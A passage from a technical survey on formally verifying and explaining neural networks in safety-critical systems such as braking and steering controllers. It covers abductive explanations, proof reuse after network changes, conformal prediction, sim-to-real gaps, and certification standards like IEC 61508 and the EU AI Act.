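When $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, the car also brakes, with $y = 1.2$. Here the explanation must include both inputs, since changing either to 0 brings $y$ below 1.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if they changed. The first point has one, $x_1$, and the second has two, $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) explain in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. An engineer who has all the explanations of one kind can therefore work out the other kind without running a verifier again.

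Tools for neural networks usually let inputs outside the explanation change only by a set amount. If each input may change by up to 0.4 from $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, then $x_1$ is at least 0.6, $y$ is at least 1.2, and the explanation is empty. An empty explanation means that the decision is locally robust. But the limit also makes explanations weaker than they look. If an explanation consists of 100 pixels and the others may change by only 5% of the brightness range, larger changes to the other pixels may still affect the decision.

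An ordinary abductive explanation also guarantees only the decision, so the model's confidence can still vary. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out this limitation and extends the definition to cover confidence.

### Freeing one input at a time

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard algorithm:

1. Fix all inputs at their actual values, which trivially forces the decision.
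2. Free one input and ask a verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave this input free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining input.

The algorithm needs only one pass over the inputs, because an input that it could not free earlier cannot be freed later, when more of the other inputs can vary.

However, the explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to free the inputs. At $x_1 = 0.6$, $x_2 = 0.9$, with changes of up to 0.4 allowed, fixing either input alone guarantees that the car brakes. If the algorithm tries to free $x_1$ first, it returns $x_2$ as the explanation, and vice versa. Both explanations are correct. In larger networks, one order may give a much longer explanation than another.

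The same point shows why a program cannot test each input separately and then free every one that passed. Each of the two inputs passes on its own, but when both are free, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ give $y = 0.7$ and the car does not brake.

Explaining how a network classifies a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit takes one call to the verifier per pixel, or about 13 hours if each call takes a minute. Each call solves an NP-complete problem. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computing time by merging neurons that behave similarly. They account for the error this introduces, so an explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too imprecise to show that an input can be left out of the explanation, they split some of the merged neurons again. The method reduced computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets.

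*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Bound propagation gives a linear limit on how much a wrong class can gain on the right one, which splits into one contribution per pixel. Suppose the right class leads by 10 points and freeing three pixels could reduce that lead by at most 2, 3 and 7 points. A program can free the first two together, because they reduce the lead by at most 5 points in total, but it can't free all three. It then recalculates the limits with these two pixels free and looks for more to free.

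On a small convolutional network for digits, this method took 5.6 seconds and left 122 pixels in the explanation, compared with 57 seconds and 160 pixels for VeriX+, the best earlier tool. On one of the four networks in the main comparison, however, its explanations were slightly longer than those from VeriX+ (333 inputs versus 313).

### How large a network can be

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that truly minimal explanations are limited to networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it can determine whether a pixel matters, so the algorithm has to keep that pixel in the explanation.

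To remedy this, De Palma and colleagues sort the pixels into three groups: those the verifier can free, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it cannot decide. While testing later pixels, their program lets the undecided ones vary too. This makes counterexamples easier to find, so the program can at least show which pixels are decisive in combination with the undecided ones. They applied it to a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million weights, apparently the largest with a formal explanation so far. Averaged over only three images, the standard method took four hours per digit and found no counterexamples, while theirs took 74 minutes, found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

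| Network | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Average time | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds | yes |
| ResNet-2B, small colour photographs | 2/255 | 548 of 1,024 | about 32 minutes | not proved |
| CNN-7, digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes | not proved |

The last two explanations contain more than half the image. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) says that abductive explanations often involve too many inputs for people to take in. Even the 114 pixels in the first row are more than a driver or pilot could use. Using larger units can shorten explanations. *MiSS* (2026) groups the points of a three-dimensional scan into patches and looks for a minimal set of patches that preserves the classification, although its test for sufficiency is only probabilistic.

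Another approach drops the requirement that an explanation be a list of inputs. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, compute a formula that describes a whole region of inputs with the same decision. To save time, they can fix some neurons in the state they have at the actual input. In the two-input network, both ReLUs are active at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. If they stay active, $y$ is $2x_1$, and the explanation becomes

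$$x_1 \ge 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad |x_2| \le x_1$$

This is more general than "$x_1$ equals 1" in that it covers other values of $x_1$, and it also shows how the inputs relate. However, it misses some inputs at which the car brakes, because the solver ignored the other states of the ReLUs. Kolárik and colleagues report explanations for deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle, but acknowledge that the formulas remain large and complex. People need another tool to visualise them.

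### Importance scores

Most explanations used in practice come from faster methods without guarantees. The best known is SHAP, which gives each input a score based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP reveals the inputs one after another and records how much each one changes the average output. An input's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

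Létoffé and colleagues give a small example in which the scores mislead. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees it. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the average to 1, a change of +0.25, and revealing $x_2$ then changes nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ raises the average to 1.25 and $x_1$ lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. Averaging each input's changes over the two orders gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.25, so an engineer who relied on these scores would investigate the wrong input.

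*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concluded from such cases that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". That conclusion is too strong. The two scores add up to 0.25, exactly the difference between the output and the average, as they should under SHAP. They measure how each input moves the average, which is not what abductive explanations describe. A model built by hand also cannot show how often the two methods conflict in trained networks.

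Létoffé and colleagues want to repair SHAP. They blame its use of the average output as the payoff, and propose a payoff based on sufficiency, in which a set of inputs is worth 1 if it forces the output and 0 otherwise. With this payoff, $x_1$ scores 1 in the example and $x_2$ scores 0. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), SHAP's original developers came to favour a different payoff, which fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, because of its causal interpretation. That payoff would not help in the example, because the inputs there are already independent.

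Other fast methods do search for sufficient sets of inputs, but check them only on samples. Bassan and colleagues tested two of them, Anchors and SIS, with a verifier. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small colour photographs, and those from SIS did worse on all three. Anchors took about half a second per digit, compared with two minutes for a verified explanation. The test is severe because a single counterexample fails a set that works for nearly all inputs, but this is appropriate if an attacker can choose the input.

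### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image according to how much they influence the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the guided backpropagation method produced similar maps even after every layer had been randomized. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the outline of, for example, a bird, but the outline comes from the image and reveals little about what the network learned. Maps from other methods, including Grad-CAM, did change.

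Two replies questioned the test but not the principle behind it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so its earlier failure may have depended on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that pure-noise maps easily score well, because noise always changes. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a map is correct. An abductive explanation avoids this dispute because its definition specifies what would make it wrong, and a verifier can check for that.

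### Extracting a tree or an automaton

Engineers can approximate the whole network with a readable model, such as a decision tree, instead of explaining its decisions one by one. A decision tree is a series of questions about the inputs, and a training program can learn one from the network's outputs. For the two-input network, the simplest useful tree has one question, whether $x_1 \ge 0.5$, and the decision is to brake only if the answer is yes.

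A verifier can check the tree one branch at a time. In the first branch it proves that the network always brakes, since $y$ is never less than $2x_1$. In the second it finds a counterexample such as $x_1 = 0.3$, $x_2 = 0.9$, where the network brakes and the tree does not. If all inputs are equally likely, their outputs differ on one sixteenth of them. An engineer can therefore trust the tree when its output is "brake", but not when its output is "don't brake". Adding more tests to the tree would reduce this fraction, but a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary with steps, so for a network with many inputs it may grow too large to read.

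Formal explanations are much easier to compute for trees than for networks, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that much of the research has therefore concentrated on trees and similar models. But an explanation of a tree applies to a network only where someone has proved that the two agree.

For a network with memory, the equivalent is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them as inputs arrive. Suppose a network monitors a driver's eyes and raises an alarm after three consecutive frames with the eyes closed. An automaton with four states, for zero, one, two and three closed frames, describes this behavior completely. An extraction program feeds many input sequences to the network and assigns two sequences to the same state if the network responds identically to whatever follows them.

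That procedure relies on samples, so its result needs a proof too. A verifier can chain ten copies of the network and search for a sequence of ten frames on which the network and the automaton disagree. Even if it proves that no such sequence exists, the two could still disagree on the eleventh frame. To cover sequences of any length, engineers have to assign each automaton state a region of the network's memory values and prove that every possible frame leads from one region into the correct next one with the correct output. Finding such regions is as hard as finding a barrier certificate.

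### Decisions based on named concepts

The remaining option is to design the system so that part of its reasoning is readable from the start. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for autonomous cyber-physical systems that combines neural networks with symbolic AI, replacing some of the learned layers with explicit rules and facts. In such a car, a network might output "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", and a rule might make the car brake for any pedestrian within its stopping distance. The rule and the facts it used then explain the decision in words a driver can understand.

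The framework is at an early stage, and its designers list combining several sensors, adapting to change and verification as open challenges. Its explanations also refer only to concepts such as "pedestrian", without showing how the network derived them from pixels. If the network mistakes a poster for a pedestrian, the explanation correctly states that the car braked because a pedestrian was detected, but the engineer still has to examine the pixels to find out why.

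Prototype networks justify a decision with similar training examples. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends a method for finding minimal sets of such examples that guarantee the prediction. An engineer could then see that a cone resembled a particular helicopter, though not necessarily which feature they share.

### Do explanations help people?

Boumazouza and colleagues compare formal explanations only by size, while Bassan and colleagues compare them by size and computing time. Neither group tested whether anyone could use the explanations. User studies have mostly examined heuristic explanations, with mixed results.

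In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants said that SHAP helped them understand a prediction in 82 of 200 cases, and that LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, did so in 86. Without an explanation, they said they understood it in only 7. Such self-reports can be wrong. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), Shapley-based explanations gave people the impression that they knew how to obtain a different outcome, but when tested, they did about as well as people without any explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which resemble contrastive ones, helped with this task but may have made people worse at predicting the system's behaviour.

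An explanation that helps a person correct one decision may therefore be a poor way to teach an operator what to expect. Its usefulness also depends on the audience. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts on data protection requirements, reactions to SHAP plots ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". None of these studies put people under the time pressure of a takeover. Vanderbilt University's *CAREER* research project, which uses formal methods to explain cyber-physical systems, includes a planned evaluation in emergency response in Nashville that would come closer to those conditions.

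### What an explanation adds to a proof

If a verifier has proved that a network brakes at every gap up to 25 metres, an explanation of why it braked at 20 metres adds no evidence for that property. SafeTRANS likewise describes explainability as a complement to a system that is already assumed to be safe.

An explanation can still show that engineers proved the wrong property. An abductive explanation is itself a small proved specification, but a program finds it, so nobody has to think of it first. In the two-input example, the explanation is that the car brakes whenever $x_1$ is 1, whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_2$ comes from a second sensor that was meant to prevent false alarms, the engineer has discovered a missing requirement. Similarly, a network can be provably robust around a photograph of a stop sign while the explanation consists of pixels in the sky behind it. Since explanations are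 not unique, the engineer should look for others before concluding that the network ignores the sign, but the finding is a good reason to verify the network on signs with different backgrounds.

Operators need explanations most when a proof's assumptions fail. The proof about the camera, planner and brakes assumed a dry road, so it does not help a driver on a wet one. A warning that the car can no longer stop within the distance its camera covers gives the driver a reason to slow down.

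## Keeping a proof valid when the network or its surroundings change

Engineers who move a learning component to another vehicle, chip or city need to check both whether it still works and whether its old proof still applies, because one can be true without the other. In a loaded van with weak brakes, the braking network $0.2 \times \max(0, 40 - d)$ still meets its specification for gaps $d$ up to 25 metres, but the van crashes. Retraining the network for the van may make it work well, but the old proof covers only the old weights.

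### When the network changes

After verifying a network, developers often retrain it on new data, compress it to fit a small onboard computer, or translate it for a different chip. Compression usually means quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, or pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little.

A proof can survive such a change if it had room to spare. Suppose engineers proved that the old network's output $y$ never exceeds 2, while the specification allows 2.5. If the new output $y'$ differs from $y$ by at most 0.5 for every input in the same set, then

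$$y' \;\le\; y + 0.5 \;\le\; 2.5$$

A proof that holds with a margin can be reused after fine-tuning once someone has shown that the old and new networks differ by less than that margin. The new network then inherits the property without a separate analysis. This is an exception to Ullrich and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning makes all earlier proofs obsolete.

A classifier's margin is the winning class's lead in score over the runner-up. If no score changes by more than $\tau$, the lead changes by at most $2\tau$, because the winner can lose $\tau$ while a rival gains $\tau$. A class with a proved lead of 3 points therefore still wins if each score changes by less than 1.5 points. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) verifies a pruned network, which is easier, and uses this rule to transfer the result back to the original.

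Equivalence checking bounds the difference between two networks. Bounding each network separately and subtracting gives very loose limits. Suppose compression changes the first sum in the two-input network from $x_1 + x_2$ to $1.1x_1 + x_2$. Intervals put the old output between 0 and 4 and the new one between 0 and 4.1, so the difference could be as large as 4.1. Following the difference itself through the layers gives a tighter bound. The first sums differ by $0.1x_1$, which is at most 0.1 in either direction, and the second sums are identical. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1, and the new output never exceeds 2.1.

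Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, implemented this idea in a tool called VeryDiff. On pruned ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved 150 equivalences, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, and was typically 15 times faster on the problems that both solved. On pruned digit classifiers, it proved 352 equivalences, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples. VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the weights of the two networks differ more.

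Two classifiers that give almost the same scores can still choose different classes when the top scores are nearly tied. Pruning always changes some answers, so proving that both networks choose the same class for every input is usually impossible. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the old network's confidence exceeds a threshold. For networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On three of these networks, neither tool could prove agreement at a threshold below 99.99999%, which is an extremely limited guarantee. An equivalent network also repeats the old network's mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian.

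*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) lets a compressed network differ more from the original on a small share of inputs. A strict check rejects both a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs and one that deviates on 10%, while SimCert can distinguish between them. But the share measures volume in the input space, and a car may spend much of its time in the 0.5% where the networks differ.

Rounding differences on a new chip can change a network's outputs even when the weights are identical. *EquivFusion* (2026) presents a tool for comparing a PyTorch program with a netlist, which lists a chip's gates and the connections between them. The paper's example computes the dot product of two short lists of 8-bit numbers, which is far simpler than a complete network.

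If a component has a contract, engineers only have to show that the new version meets the contract and, as Zheng and colleagues add, that its data keep the same meaning for the other components. They don't need to compare old and new outputs.

### Reusing an earlier proof

If the new network differs too much for the margin, someone has to verify it again. Incremental verification speeds this up by reusing work from the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the case splits. In the branch-and-bound example, the verifier calculated five limits for the two-input network. Two of them showed only that it had to split further, and the other three completed the proof. After a small change in the weights, the verifier can begin with those three cases. This is sound whatever the new weights are, because the cases still cover every input and the verifier recalculates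 each limit. The networks must have the same architecture, and the old splits help less if the network has changed a lot.

*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses small sets of contradictory constraints from the old proof. These sets carried over better to quantized networks than to pruned ones, because pruning disturbs which neurons are active together. According to the paper, the method's overall speed may be unsatisfactory, largely because it uses a conventional linear-programming solver.

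Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU signs that the verifier has already ruled out. The earlier example, $z_2 \le 0$ for the violation $y > 2.5$ in the two-input network, is a conflict. A conflict stays valid if the input set shrinks, because a combination that is impossible in the whole set is also impossible in any part of it.

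It does not stay valid if the weights change. Suppose retraining multiplies the first ReLU's output by 1.5. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $z_2$ is 0 and $y$ is now 3, so a verifier that still relied on the old conflict could report a false proof. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore apply the method only to series of related questions about one fixed network:

- To find the largest change that a digit classifier tolerates, the average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. The number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
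- To verify Lyapunov certificates for a spacecraft controller, the verifier repeatedly halved the input region. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
- For formal explanations of traffic-sign decisions, the final explanations were hardly shorter (844 inputs instead of 849), though the method usually shortened them sooner.

This helps an engineer who narrows the conditions of use after a failed proof, but not one who retrains the network.

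### Outside the proved set

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is meant to be used in, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Developers describe it in words, but a verifier needs a set $X$ of numerical inputs. Even if $X$ matches the description at first, it may stop matching as roads and weather change. Distribution shift occurs when the data in operation come to differ statistically from the training or test data.

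A proof over $X$ gives no information about inputs outside $X$. Compare the braking network with

$$g(d) = 0.2\max(0, 40 - d) + 10\max(0, d - 25)$$

The original network and $g$ give identical outputs for gaps up to 25 metres, so every proof about those gaps applies to both. At a gap of 30 metres, the original commands braking of 2 m/s², while $g$ commands 52 m/s².

One response is to detect when an input leaves $X$. For the braking network, a monitor only needs to compare the gap with 25. For a camera network verified around individual photographs, the same test would raise an alarm at almost every new image. Engineers can instead calculate how unusual an image is compared with the training data, though this score can be wrong, or monitor the conditions directly, for instance with a rain sensor and a map. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring operating conditions and contract assumptions,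 but warn that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states that software cannot observe in time. An alarm is also useful only if the system has a backup that works in the new conditions.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, introduced earlier for a camera's errors, gives a range $C(x)$ for an unknown quantity $y$, such as the true distance to an obstacle, with

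$$P(y \in C(x)) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta$$

The range is the network's estimate plus or minus the $k$-th smallest of its errors on $n$ examples kept out of training, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. In the camera example, this was the 990th of 999 errors.

The derivation assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list, so it exceeds the $k$-th old error with probability at most $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\delta$. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend the method partly because it scales to complex autonomous systems.

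The guarantee holds on average over all conditions. If 1% of the images show fog, a range with 99% coverage could be wrong for every foggy image.

A coverage guarantee of $1 - \delta$ weakens when conditions change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage remains at least $1 - \delta - \rho$ if the new distribution is within $\rho$ of the old one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If 95% of the images in a new city follow the old distribution and 5% are of a new kind, $\rho$ is at most 0.05, and a 99% guarantee becomes 94%. But using the bound requires knowing $\rho$, and a move from summer to winter can make it close to 1.

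Several methods are designed to restore the coverage. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates on unlabelled data from the new setting. On three image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but increased the number of possible answers allowed per image.

The system can also cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that using the calculated error limits to adjust the controller may invalidate the guarantee, because the adjusted controller produces different data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) avoids this problem by testing complete runs of the final controller. If 1,000 independent runs from randomly drawn starting states include no failure, there is 95% confidence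 that the controller is safe from at least 99.7% of such states. The tested starting states must still follow the same distribution as those in use.

### Steering in conditions nobody drove

A stronger response to distribution shift is to include more conditions in $X$. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried this in *Testing Between the Test Cases* for networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. They used two roads in the driving simulator CARLA, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks have five layers and between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car drives at a constant 20 miles per hour.

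The simulator renders each place along the road twice from exactly the same camera position, once clear and once, for example, in fog. The verified set consists of all blends of the two images:

$$x(s) = x_\text{clear} + s\,(x_\text{fog} - x_\text{clear}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The verifier therefore has one unknown number per place instead of thousands of pixels. It divides the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and applies CROWN to each, which gives guaranteed limits on how much the fog can change the steering from its value in the clear image.

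To judge those limits, Ghalan and colleagues calculated how much steering error the lane allows. The car has 0.668 metres of room on each side. At speed $v$ and with a distance $L$ between the axles, a steady steering error $\Delta$ (in radians) moves the car sideways in $T$ seconds by

$$\frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta$$

They chose $T = 1.85$ seconds to fit the highway drives and kept it for the arterial road. With this value, an error of 0.84 degrees leaves no room for further error. A network passes if its average deviation over a lap stays below this limit, even when the fog's strength varies from place to place.

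Each entry in the table gives the result of simulated laps in the full-strength condition, followed by the result of verification:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all four conditions | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved |
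| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all four conditions | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, proved |

The results agree in 10 of 12 cases, and each verification took a few minutes on one GPU. In the other two, uniform fog or darkness never breaks the limit, but fog or darkness that varies in strength along the road can push the average to about 1.2 times the limit. These are real violations of the specification, and laps in CARLA could not have revealed them because the simulator applies each condition uniformly.

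The evidence for failures between test cases comes from the network trained in clear conditions, tested on the arterial. At full strength, fog shifted its average steering by 0.69 times the limit and low sun by 0.37 times, so both would have passed a check that used only full-strength images. At intermediate strengths, the shift reached 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun.

The car left its lane at full strength, where the average was within the limit, so Ghalan and colleagues are wrong to attribute the failure to these intermediate values. The laps show that the criterion can miss a failure, perhaps because errors to the left and right cancel out in the average. The network that passed verification for low sun on the arterial is another warning, since it drifted 2.19 feet from the centre of the lane, exactly the room available. Nobody has yet driven the networks at the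 intermediate strengths.

Blended images may also differ from real light fog. The researchers first tried a physical formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network steered quite differently on the formula's images than on the simulator's. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with random elements, and they did not test on a real road.

The study also shows that little carries over between operating domains. On the arterial, 16 more networks trained in all four conditions drove 83 laps under a stricter standard, and none passed. After ruling out network size, image resolution and chance, Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the road, whose tightest bends have about half the radius of the highway's.

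### From the simulator to the road

Prebet and colleagues distinguish two gaps, one between a proof's model and the simulator and one between the simulator and reality. A proof about equations must remain valid across both before it applies to a real car.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) measures the gap between model and simulator. An earlier controller for a small wheeled robot allowed for this gap but was designed for a simulator that always responds in the same way. In 1,000 simulated runs with that controller from the same starting point, random variation caused 44 collisions. The new method bounds the average difference between model and simulator for each state and command, with a stated probability. Applying the result to a real system still requires assuming that the simulator is close to reality.

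*Case Study* (2019) tested verified networks in the real world. They steered a small racing car around a corner in a corridor, using 21 laser distance readings. Of twelve networks, the verifier Verisig proved that seven would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. Each of the twelve then made ten runs in a real corridor of the same dimensions. Reflective surfaces there could deflect a laser ray so that the sensor reported open space, so the researchers ran the tests once with most of these surfaces covered and once without covers. Adding up the published results gives:

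| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

*Case Study* describes the verification result as strongly correlated with safe performance, but these totals hardly support that. With the surfaces covered, 91% of runs by verified networks were safe, compared with 90% for the others. With the surfaces uncovered, two of the verified networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs. The proofs assumed accurate sensor readings. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might not have helped, because open space is an ordinary sensor reading.

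Waite, Robey and colleagues later added the reflections to the model in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They trained a classifier on recorded scans to predict which rays would go missing, added a network that repairs the scans, and verified the car with both. The proof covers only the reflections that the classifier predicts, so a new metal door would require new data.

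More recent results on real machines are better, though the guarantees are weaker. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor. They enlarged the region of starting states step by step and tested each enlargement on random simulated runs. The final guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of runs from the region break a safety limit or perform worse than promised. About 460 independent runs without a failure are enough to establish this. For the quadrotor, the region was 224 times as large as the one covered by a mathematical certificate for a conventional linear controller.

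The networks completed their tasks on the real machines, including when a powerful fan was blowing at the machines. The linear controller, which was the one with a mathematical certificate, failed on the quadrotor when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between the controller's model and the real aircraft.

They also found that quadrotor networks from the first training stage, with a smaller safe region, failed in a second, more detailed simulator. They conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer, but the later networks had also trained longer, which may explain part of the improvement. The simulated runs did not include the fan, so the 99% guarantee does not cover the networks' success against it in tests.

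## How proofs count in safety certification

Developers of a safety-critical system usually have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe. Many write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning so that an assessor can trace the claim to the tests.

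### One branch of an assurance case

Take a car whose neural network turns a sensor's reading of the gap ahead into a braking rate. One branch of its assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From any speed up to 11 m/s, the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle | Calculation from the claims below |
| The network commands at least 3 m/s² at every reading up to 25 m | A verifier's proof |
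| The verifier's answer is correct | A second program that checks the proof |
| The car's chip computes what the verifier analysed | Tests on the chip |
| The sensor overstates the gap by at most 1.5 m | Test drives |
| The brakes deliver the commanded rate within 0.3 s | Tests with worn pads and full loads |
| The system operates only on dry roads | Tests of the rain sensor that switches it off |

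The calculation in the first row adds the distance the car travels before the brakes respond to its braking distance:

$$0.3 \times 11 + \frac{11^2}{2 \times 3} = 23.5 \text{ metres}$$

When the reading falls to 25 metres, the true gap is at least 23.5 metres, so the car stops just in time.

The proof about the network supports only the second row. If tests show that worn brakes deliver 80% of the commanded rate, the car needs 28.5 metres and the top claim is false, although the proof is still correct. The engineers could then lower the claimed speed to 9.9 metres per second without verifying the network again. An assessor who sees only the proof cannot tell which of the two speeds is justified.

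### What standards and laws require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have based their own standards on it. Its 2010 edition recommends formal methods for conventional software, most strongly at the highest of its four safety levels, but does not require them. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants. Fink, Adiego and colleagues write in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that shut a plant down when a process becomes dangerous.

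Three newer documents cover machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles. Fink and colleagues write that all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

In aviation, EASA's guidance on learning assurance sets objectives and leaves the choice of method to the developer. Cofer (2023) reports that Collins Aerospace proposed formal methods to EASA as a way to meet several of these objectives. EASA is still writing its AI regulations. It published the first proposal in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will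 apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The industry standard meant to fill in the technical detail is late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). In early December 2026 it was still a draft, and the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed 31 December as the new target. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

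Cofer's outline of an earlier draft had four stages. First, developers use the operational design domain to define the data and train the network. Second, they check how the trained network responds to inputs between the training examples, to small disturbances and to inputs near the edge of the domain. Third, they implement the network as ordinary software. Fourth, they show that its properties still hold on the target hardware. A verifier can help most in the second stage. The fourth stage covers the rounding problem, which a proof about real numbers does not address.

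Cofer thought small networks with simple inputs might be approved even where a failure would be catastrophic. Developers would have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, and he listed formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing as ways to do this. For functions whose failure would be minor, he suggested treating the network as a black box and testing it against its requirements, perhaps with some documentation of the data and architecture.

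The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but does not mention formal verification. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. A developer who follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

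| Document | Field | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety systems | Recommended for conventional software |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Neural networks not considered |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Recommended, according to Fink and colleagues |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Recommended, according to Fink and colleagues |
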